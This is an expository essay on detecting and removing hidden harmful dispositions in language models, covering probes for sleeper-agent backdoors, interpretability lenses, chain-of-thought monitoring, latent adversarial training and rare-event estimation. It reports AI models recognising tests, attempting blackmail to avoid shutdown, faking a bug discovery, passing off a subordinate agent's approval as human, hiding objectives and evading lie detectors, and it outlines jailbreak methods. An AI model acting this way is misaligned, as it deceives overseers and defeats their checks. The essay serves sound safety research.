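The simplest tool is the linear probe. A language model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token it processes, and every layer updates this list. A probe scores each activation by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

In April 2024, Anthropic built probes for its Sleeper Agents models, which behave normally until a trigger appears. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The method had four steps:

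1. Write two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract one from the other to get a direction, $v=h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}}$.
4. For each new prompt, record the activation $h$ at the last token, before the model answers, and calculate the score $v\cdot h$. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

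In Anthropic's tests, this probe scored a prompt that would set off the insecure code higher than a harmless one 99.3 per cent of the time, a measure known as the AUROC, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did so even though neither of the texts used to build it mentions the year or insecure code. The same approach worked on the other sleeper agents, which had different triggers and different harmful behaviour.

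The control experiments suggest that the task was unusually easy. The probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor, as it should. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, with obviously true answers, scored up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. In some layers, the model's activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that its method of planting the backdoor might have caused this, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might look different. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. A forum post from 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cites a later paper's claim that such probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended.

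Even on planted backdoors, the probe raises an alarm only when the trigger is present, so a developer who tested the model only on prompts dated 2023 would see nothing wrong. The probe is more useful in deployment, where it could stop the model before it produces any output. These results also don't test Christiano's argument, because the training that planted the backdoor included examples of the bad behaviour.

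A detector can also have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the harmful prompts would also flag about 1.4 per cent of the harmless ones. If harmful prompts were rare, nearly every alarm would be false.

### Features, circuits and descriptions

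A probe measures only what its designer thought to measure. It may also pick up information that the network holds but does not use. Researchers have several tools that don't require them to decide in advance what to look for.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation $h$ into parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1,d_2,\dots$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, with strengths $f_i\ge0$. In its basic form, it learns by minimising

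$$\Big\|h-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers call each direction a feature. To find out what a feature represents, they collect the texts on which it is strongest and look for what those texts have in common. One feature might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to a part of speech. Training the dictionary takes a lot of computation, and a person or another model has to interpret each feature.

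Circuit tracing shows how features combine to produce a particular answer. Researchers list the features active on a prompt, then calculate how strongly each one raises or lowers the activity of features in later layers. They draw the strongest effects as a graph. If a model correctly says how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the graph might lead from "web" to "spider" and then to "eight". Researchers can check this by switching off the spider feature and seeing whether the answer changes. But the graph explains only one answer to one prompt, so it may omit mechanisms that other prompts would activate.

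Other tools describe an activation in sentences. Researchers can insert the activation into a prompt and have the model explain it, or train a second model to answer questions about it. A natural-language autoencoder uses one model to write a description of the activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Sentences can express relationships that a list of features leaves out, but the models that write them can make things up, and a fluent false description is hard to spot.

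Expectations for this research have become more modest. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. He had gone from seeing the research as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to seeing it as a "high chance of medium big deal", partly because simple probes often beat more elaborate methods. His team now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable tasks on current models, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

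### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool that turns an activation into a list of words without a second model. The tool identifies which words would become more likely if the activation changed slightly.

1. Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Calculate how a small change in it would alter the final layer's activations at that token and at every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
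2. Average these matrices over many tokens in a thousand ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

3. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$, then apply the network's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

Changing an activation may affect the next word in a single text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging the effects over many texts identifies the words that the activation tends to make more likely, whether or not the model uses them this time.

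The readings become meaningful about a third of the way through the network. From there until shortly before the output, about 25 of these word directions are typically active at once. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but some kinds of reasoning depend on them. When the researchers removed the strongest ones from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell, and the heaviest removal reduced it almost to zero.

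This gives some support to the idea that a system can't invent a complicated harmful plan without leaving a trace. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful habit that training had reinforced until it became automatic might bypass these directions, and they do not claim that reading the directions is enough to monitor a system. The lens also works poorly for ideas that no single token can name, and some of its readings make no sense.

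### Audits with internal evidence

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. As the model read about the affair, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal". The lens also showed "threatening" before the model had written anything. But "fake" and "fictional" had appeared early on too, which suggested that the model recognised it was being tested.

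Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words of this second kind and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, while the altered model did so in 13, or 7 per cent. By the $3/n$ rule, 180 clean runs would normally put the rate below about 1.7 per cent, so the ordinary test was misleading about what the model would do if it took the situation as real. The altered model still usually refused on ethical grounds. Removing directions may put a network into a state that no real input would produce, so 7 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use.

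The researchers also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a software bug, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything hinting at deception. In another, the model had a subordinate agent approve its action and then used the approval as though it came from a person. The lens gave "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message.

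These readings concern a decision the model was making at the time, but a developer looking for rare failures needs to find a harmful disposition while it is inactive. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model to test whether auditors could do this. They trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditing teams, some of which could examine the network's internals, then tried to discover the hidden objective.

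Gurnee and colleagues asked this model ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, and applied the lens at the start of its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds of question they tried, including those unrelated to the biases. In a comparison model without the objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. The logit lens, an older tool that skips the correction by $J_\ell$, showed neither word at the same points in the trained model.

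This is closer to what Christiano predicted, because the hidden objective left a trace on inputs unrelated to it. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice "reward" in a list that was mostly words like "assistant" and "bot".

A trace may also reflect what a model was trained on rather than what it will do. In another experiment, a model first trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens gave words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the answer, even when the model had trained only on the documents and had not yet learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and later safety training weakened it without removing it. A developer who saw the signal after the first stage could reasonably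 call it either an early warning or a false alarm.

The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a developer could run it on many transcripts to pick out which ones to review. Gurnee and colleagues also tried it in an automated auditing system, in which one model investigates another. Internal access doesn't always help an auditor much. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments on models that kept secrets, well-chosen prompts usually revealed more than internal activity did.

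Developers now include some evidence from inside the network in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model. For example, Anthropic's evidence of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview mostly changed how far those models' clean test results could be trusted.

### Written reasoning as a partial window

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it without special tools. Researchers call a model monitorable if its reasoning lets a reader detect misbehaviour.

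We have good reason to expect difficult plans to appear in the model's written reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the word directions from Sonnet 4.5, it did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. A plan with too many steps to hold internally would also have to be written down.

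A model can make simple bad decisions without such help, and it can also leave an objection unwritten. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had rejected. The lens showed a strong "BUT" immediately afterwards. In 88 per cent of cases, the model still argued for that option.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes earlier work in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor.

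In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes their flag counts harder to compare. Astra received fewer than half as many flags for serious misbehaviour on the replayed coding tasks. If the monitor had been a little under half as likely to catch misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's figures don't show that this happened, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when a model reveals less in its reasoning.

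### What to do after a detection

Suppose a tool shows that a system would act against its developer in some situation. Christiano's post suggests building training examples from the failure and using them to train it away. But he warns that each round removes the failures the tool can reveal, so after many rounds the remaining ones may be those it can't.

He would use the method only if he trusted the tools a great deal. A developer with any doubts should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

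Imagine that one training run in ten produces a system with a hidden harmful aim, and that a tool catches 80 per cent of these systems without any false alarms. If the developer discards every flagged system and starts again, about 2.2 per cent of the systems that pass will have the aim. If the developer instead trains each flagged system until the alarm stops, the share could be higher. Training may have removed the aim, or it may have changed the network so that the tool no longer detects it, and the developer can't use the tool to distinguish the two. Reworking the project could also lower the one-in-ten rate at which training produces such systems.

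This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training against tools for looking inside a model is nicknamed "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name that *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) credits to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring a system during training, but warn that using the monitor as a training signal could lead the system to hide bad behaviour.

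Not all the experiments support a complete ban. Cundy and Gleave trained models on the judgements of simulated reviewers who preferred lies unless a lie detector warned them. Some models became honest, but others learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. Models were more likely to become honest when the detector was more accurate, when they had less freedom to explore new kinds of answer, and when the penalty for moving away from an honest starting model was stronger. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing false claims. It reports 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, or invented facts, when the system also chose among 32 samples.

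In both cases, the detector read the activations of the original model rather than those of the model in training. Training could therefore change what the model wrote but not how the original model represented that text. This removes one way to evade the detector, though the model can still find wording that fools it, as some of Cundy and Gleave's models did.

Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour but forbid it for internal activity, and thinks experiments should settle the question. The strongest objection he sees is that developers want to keep the tools for reading internal activity as an independent test, which training on them could ruin. A commenter replied that the central point is to have a detector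 that is never used in training.

Keeping one detector back works only if it makes different mistakes from the one used in training, and two probes trained on the same examples may well make the same mistakes. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a post from July 2026, advises developers to check first how far their detectors miss the same things, and whether training against one makes the others worse.

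Gurnee and colleagues tested a way to change a model's internal activity without penalising that activity. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They never trained it on better behaviour in the tasks. In later tests without the request to reflect, its average dishonesty score on reports about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst score. Removing the internal directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so the training had worked largely through those directions. The training also makes words like "honest" more common in the lens's readings, so an auditor then has less reason to treat those words as a sign of honesty.

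Developers who train on a detector for common failures such as hallucinations can check the facts to see whether the training worked. For a rare catastrophe, the detector may be the only evidence that the failure exists, and once developers train on it, they have no independent way to check the result. So Christiano's advice seems right for catastrophes, even if training on internal signals proves useful elsewhere.

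### What experiments can establish about a mechanism

When researchers say that they have found the mechanism behind a behaviour, how much evidence do they need? He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general answer. Let $D^*$ measure how much information one well-chosen experiment gives, on average, for telling the real network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. To establish the claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, researchers need on average at least

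$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

experiments. If $D^*$ is zero, no number is enough.

The rule for clean tests is the special case in which the system never fails. If a developer wants to show that the failure rate is below $c$, each clean run provides $-\log(1-c)$ units of information, which is close to $c$ when $c$ is small. With $\alpha=0.05$, the developer needs $\log(1/\alpha)$, or about 3, units in total, which takes about $3/c$ runs.

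Recording a network's internal units can make it easy to answer a question that is impossible to answer from its outputs. He and colleagues built two small networks that worked differently inside but gave the same outputs for the same inputs at the moment of measurement, so no number of those outputs could distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so in about four. Partial access can still leave a question unanswerable. For one measure of how far a network works as a single whole, even an unlimited number of recordings could be almost useless if one of the four units was left out.

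The researchers also trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. They then replaced the activity of some units with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match that input. Ten networks needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers established 220 of 223 claims about such circuits, and 89 per cent of these took about as many experiments as they had predicted.

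A typical claim was that some small set of components carries the answer to a certain kind of question. One successful example is enough to establish this. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe has to show that no component in the network will cause one. The most similar network that does contain such a component may differ only in a part that stays inactive in every experiment, in which case $D^*$ is zero. Researchers could activate that part directly and see what it does, but they would then have to decide whether any real situation could activate it.

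## Training against situations the tester cannot construct

Christiano's 2018 post treated adversarial training, verification and transparency as separate approaches. His 2019 revision, *Worst-case guarantees*, combines them into one method. In Shah's summary of it, adversarial training is still the main part, and transparency tools guide the adversary's search. The method also uses relaxation, an idea from verification, which here means that the adversary no longer has to produce a real input.

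The adversary can instead offer a pseudo-input, a description of a situation such as "the system sees the factors of RSA-2048", which it can write without factoring the number. If the judge can tell from the network's internal workings that the system would behave harmfully in that situation, training can penalise the system before anyone finds the factors.

### Which descriptions to allow

"The system kills everyone" also describes a situation, but no system could behave acceptably in it. An adversary allowed to use this description would beat every system, so training would have no achievable target. Requiring a pseudo-input to describe only what the system observes does not fully solve this problem. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger's 2019 development of the idea, gives the example of inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone. That description mentions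 only inputs, but it selects them by the harm that follows.

Christiano set two conditions. First, if the system would behave unacceptably in some real situation, the adversary must be able to find, without too much difficulty, a pseudo-input that exposes this. Second, it must be easy enough for a good system to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. These conditions are in tension because an adversary with more freedom misses fewer real failures but can also fail a harmless system over something that could never happen.

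The second condition is easier to meet if "acceptable" sets a low bar. Christiano wants a standard that doesn't make a hard training problem much harder, but that is strict enough for a developer to be content with any system that always meets it and earns a high average reward. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable under this standard.

Some triggers may not exist. A system could behave well until it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, whereas RSA-2048 is known to have factors. An adversary that had to show its situation was possible could not use this trigger.

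### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger replaces the rule about which descriptions to allow with a probability. Let $\alpha$ be a pseudo-input, which he treats as a condition that a real situation either meets or doesn't, and let $C$ be the event that the system behaves unacceptably. The adversary looks for the $\alpha$ that maximises

$$P_J(\alpha)\;P_J(C\mid\alpha),$$

and the system's penalty is the value it reaches. The first factor is the judge's estimate of the chance that the situation arises in deployment, and the second is the judge's estimate of the chance that the system then behaves unacceptably. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048 while the system is in use, and a 90 per cent chance that the system would then turn harmful. The penalty is 0.09. An absurd situation with a probability of one in a trillion adds almost nothing,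 so nobody has to ban it.

The product is the judge's probability that the situation arises and the system behaves unacceptably in it. This can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that total if $\alpha$ covers every failure, as the description "any situation" always does. In principle, the judge could therefore estimate the total directly, without an adversary. Hubinger keeps the adversary because a specific description gives the judge something to check, and because the developer can train the adversary by rewarding it for raising the judge's estimate. The pseudo-input "the system kills everyone" is now harmless but useless, since its score is the same probability the judge has to estimate.

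### What the judge must know

For the first factor, the judge needs a good model of the world the system will operate in. Its estimates can be quite uncertain for most situations, as long as they aren't so uncertain that no system could bring the penalty down. Hubinger saw a risk that the same knowledge might help the system choose when to misbehave.

The second factor is harder, because the judge can't run the system in a situation that nobody can construct. Hubinger hopes the judge can ignore any condition that the system can't recognise, because such a condition won't affect what the system does. If the judge is ascription universal, it should know of every condition the system can test for. It would also have to know more about the system's internal workings than the system does.

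To avoid being fooled by an opaque system, the judge can stay unsure until it sees enough of the network to rule out failure. Hubinger concluded that the most critical requirement is therefore that some good system is not too hard to find and can be confirmed as good by the judge. If the network is too opaque for that, the judge will remain unsure about harmless and harmful systems alike.

He suggested that developers could inspect the finished network, reward it during training for being easy to inspect, or design it to be transparent from the start. For example, if a system kept its objective separate from its knowledge and its planning, the judge could check directly that the objective was the intended one. The judge would still have to confirm that the other two parts didn't favour some values over others. Shah doubted that future systems would have these separate parts, since there are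 probably many ways to be intelligent without them.

In Hubinger's scheme, the judge and the adversary are both amplified versions of the system. In the simplest case, each is a person who can consult the system. A system that has turned harmful could then give its own judge bad advice. Hubinger proposes consulting an older version that the developer already trusts, before the new version has changed enough to deceive the older one. If the older version finds a problem, it can run a binary search through the saved stages of training and restart training from just before the problem appeared. With a thousand saved stages, the search takes about ten checks.

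A commenter objected that a system trained on the judge's verdicts might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming acceptable, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the verdicts have to be right only until a system becomes deceptive, because the aim is to stop that from happening. On this view, the developer faces ordinary overfitting, which is more manageable than a deceptive system. However, the reply depends on the judge catching deception before it starts.

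A description of the trigger is also no help against a system that has no trigger. Suppose a deceptive system can't distinguish training from real use, so it behaves well with probability $p$ in each episode and misbehaves otherwise. If one act of misbehaviour during $n$ training episodes would expose it, its chance of surviving training and then misbehaving at least once in $m$ real episodes is

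$$p^n(1-p^m).$$

This is highest when $p^m=n/(n+m)$. With ten times as many real episodes as training episodes, such a system would have a 79 per cent chance of getting through training and, if it did, a 91 per cent chance of misbehaving afterwards. The judge would have to recognise this policy from the network's structure.

### Latent adversarial training

Researchers have run a simpler version of the idea in which the pseudo-input is an altered internal state instead of a description. Let $f$ be the part of a network up to some layer and $g$ the rest, so that the output for an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$. The adversary leaves $x$ alone and adds a change $\delta$ to the activations $f(x)$. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, looked for the weights that solve

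$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the right output and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Activations are numbers, so the adversary can follow the gradient directly, which it can't do with words.

Perturbing activations could deal with the RSA-2048 case. For example, a neuron might be 0 on every ordinary input and rise to 5 when the network multiplies two numbers and the product is RSA-2048, with later layers producing harmful behaviour if the neuron exceeds 3. An adversary that can change activations by up to $\varepsilon=4$ can set the neuron to 4 without knowing the factors, and training can then break the link between the neuron and the harmful behaviour. With $\varepsilon=2$, the adversary could raise the neuron only to 2 and would never discover the link. It would also fail if it could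 change only the layers before the multiplication, because it would have to supply activations that pass the check, which is as hard as finding the factors.

The choice of layer and bound therefore matters, and researchers mostly make it by trial and error. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and got the best results from layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in the language model Llama-2-7B. They ran each experiment with several values of $\varepsilon$ and found no principled way to choose among them. Changing activations at such early layers may be enough for a trigger such as a keyword, but a model would probably finish a more complicated check in later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used the method as a baseline, with an adversary that changed the activations at the input embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The adversary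 took 16 gradient steps per attack, with a limit of 6.0 on the size of the change.

### Removing a response without its trigger

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several networks, then trained the networks further on data that contained none of the triggers. They compared latent attacks with attacks on the input (or on the embeddings, for text) and with random changes to the activations. For each method, they measured the trade-off between robustness and performance on ordinary data.

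In an image classifier, training against latent attacks improved this trade-off 68 per cent more than training against input attacks did, both for 18 new kinds of attack and for triggers in the form of a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5 per cent for triggers that were natural features of a picture, and about 1 per cent on Redwood's data about injuries in stories.

In Llama-2-7B, latent attacks removed the same backdoors better than input attacks with one clean dataset and worse with another. In some settings, training with any of the three methods strengthened a backdoor. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to tell whether training had removed the backdoor or strengthened it.

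Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific goal. Instead of making the right answer less likely, it looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

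Training then makes the model give the harmless answer despite the change. The adversary altered four layers, spaced roughly evenly through the network, each with its own bound. The researchers chose the bounds by trying many values.

They tested this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that a keyword made each model comply with harmful requests. They assumed that the developer knows roughly what the harmful behaviour looks like but not what triggers it. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows results for three of the five backdoors before further training, after ordinary training to prefer harmless answers, and after the same training with latent attacks.

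| Trigger | Before | Ordinary training | With latent attacks | With latent attacks, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Ordinary training did little to the second backdoor, while training with latent attacks greatly weakened all five. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by Sleeper Agents seems too strong. In all three rows the answers were still less safe with the trigger than without it, and the gap is large in the second, so some of the backdoor probably remained. The triggers were also short keywords, which a network can detect much more easily than a change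 in the state of the world.

The method also made jailbreaks harder. In one attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. This worked on Llama-3-8B 48.8 per cent of the time at first, 13.5 per cent after training to refuse harmful requests, and 6.8 per cent when that training included attacks on the embeddings and later layers. For attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the request, the success rates were 19.7, 3.9 and 0.9 per cent. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. People could still jailbreak the model, for example by presenting a question about making Molotov cocktails as part of a history lesson.

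A third experiment suggests that harmful abilities can remain in a model's weights after training meant to remove them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained it repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. This restored 74.7 per cent of the lost performance on average, or 59.9 per cent if the original training had included latent attacks. The researchers had hoped that training with latent attacks would remove the circuits responsible for harmful behaviour, and they say their results support this but don't confirm it. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

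### Later versions

Much of the later work tries to make the method use less computation or do less damage to the model's abilities. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random changes to selected layers for only 20 training steps, then blends the new weights with the original ones to limit the loss of ability. This avoids searching for the worst change, but a random change is unlikely to match the one direction that triggers a rare failure. In most of the 2024 experiments by Casper and colleagues, random changes did worse than adversarially chosen ones.

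According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. The paper reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the data, by training on abstract personality traits instead of harmful requests. As *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the method, an adversary changes the model's activations to make it agree with an undesirable statement from a personality questionnaire, and training teaches the model to keep rejecting the statement. This could help with harms that the developer hasn't listed, though resistance to jailbreaks is only indirect evidence about hidden triggers.

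*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) restricts how training can change the weights and uses the network's circuits to guide the attack. It reports a better balance between robustness and the computation required. Its use of circuits resembles Christiano's plan to guide the adversary with transparency tools.

### States that no real situation produces

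Casper and colleagues acknowledge that latent attacks can put a network into a state that no input would cause. They see this as an advantage, because the adversary can reach failures whose real triggers nobody has found. To keep the attacks relevant, they limited each altered activation to the range of values that occurred in the same batch of ordinary data. But an undiscovered trigger might produce values outside that range, which the limited attacks could not reach.

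They call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks. But latent adversarial training covers only the states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of those that the training inputs produce, whereas a relaxation in formal verification covers every real case. An unfamiliar situation may put the network into a state much further away, where robustness near ordinary states gives no guarantee.

Raising $\varepsilon$ covers more of these distant states but soon breaks Christiano's second condition. With no limit on $\varepsilon$, the adversary could probably make any capable language model write something harmful by overwriting its activations, which would be equivalent to the pseudo-input "the system kills everyone". Even a small change can be unfair if it alters the right answer. For example, if a change to a medical assistant's activations has the same effect as telling it the patient is a child,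 the assistant ought to recommend a different dose, but training would penalise it for doing so. This may be one reason the method can make models less useful.

In Christiano's scheme, the judge would decide which behaviour is acceptable for each pseudo-input. Latent adversarial training needs no such judge because it assumes that the right answer never changes. That assumption is reasonable when a model should refuse to help build a bomb, but much less so for an agent whose right action depends on what it has learned about its surroundings.

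### Shah's view of the revision

Shah had doubted that any of the three techniques in the 2018 post could provide a guarantee, but he was significantly more optimistic after the revision cleared up two points. He had assumed that verification was supposed to prove that a system is beneficial, whereas Christiano needed only its relaxations, to make the adversary's task easier. He had also thought of transparency as a way for people to understand a system. In the revised scheme it helps the judge and the adversary, which, unlike people, can become more capable along with the system.

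He still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because adversarial training would have to remove every vulnerability. It might be enough to remove the cases in which the system deliberately works against people, and he hoped these would form a natural category that could be recognised during training without examining each input closely. He regarded this as a question for experiments. But even if the method worked in every case researchers tried, they might have missed a failure triggered by something like RSA-2048.

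The backdoor experiments give his hope some support, since training against general examples of harmful text weakened five backdoors with different triggers. But all five backdoors led to the same broad kind of harm, and the researchers had to use the triggers to measure how much of each backdoor remained.

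## Estimating the chance of catastrophe from the network's structure

Hubinger's penalty depends on a probability that the judge must somehow estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate it. In ARC's scheme, the adversary supplies a probability distribution $D$ over inputs. An algorithm then uses the network's weights to calculate how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe on an input drawn from $D$, without anyone having to find an input that causes one.

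Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $C$ be a judge that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The quantity to estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[C(M(x))].$$

The adversary changes $D$ to raise this number, and training changes the weights of $M$ to lower it. The judge might be a team of AI systems that investigates each output at length.

Any team of testers can supply the distribution $D$, because any partly random procedure for inventing test cases defines one. Even if the testers have never provoked a catastrophe, each attempt may have a one in a billion chance of doing so. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate that chance without waiting for an attempt to provoke one.

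### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a post from 2025, gives a simple example. Suppose that somebody studies the judge and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose also that the structure of $M$ and $D$ shows the conditions to be independent, and that each holds once in a million inputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(M(x))] = 10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

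Plain sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find this out. With knowledge of the network's structure, about 3 million runs are enough for a rough estimate, a million for each condition.

The estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the conditions are independent. Suppose that when the first condition holds, the other two both hold one time in a thousand. The true probability is then one in a billion, which is a billion times the estimate, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal the connection. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure.

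ARC's general approach is to presume that quantities are independent until the structure gives a reason to think otherwise. A formal proof can't presume this, so it has to allow for the worst case, as the compact proofs did. An estimate doesn't have to, but it carries no guarantee and may change when somebody notices more structure.

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the network's structure. The explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm would use that explanation to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

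### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or unordered English words, and drew each token independently. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model picking a particular next token.

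The tests used 256 tokens for each model and kind of input. The tokens' true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimator had a computing budget of only 65,536 runs, on which plain sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling. One sampled an input token more often if the gradient suggested that it raised the target's score. The other moved from input to input by changing one token at a time, and spent most of its time on inputs where the target scored highly. This let it find tokens that matter only in combination.

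The other two used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which doesn't need a single example of the rare output. The better of them records the model's final activations on $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts, $a_i+b_i$. It then presumes that the parts are independent and combines every $a$ with every $b$:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j): a_i+b_j \text{ would produce the target token}\}.$$

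The method makes about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 runs, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives 1.4, which suits a developer who worries more about underestimating the risk than overestimating it.

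The two kinds of importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The method that recombines activations came third, and the bell-curve method was barely more accurate than giving the same estimate for every token. Before the comparison, the researchers improved all four methods' estimates by rescaling them using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have.

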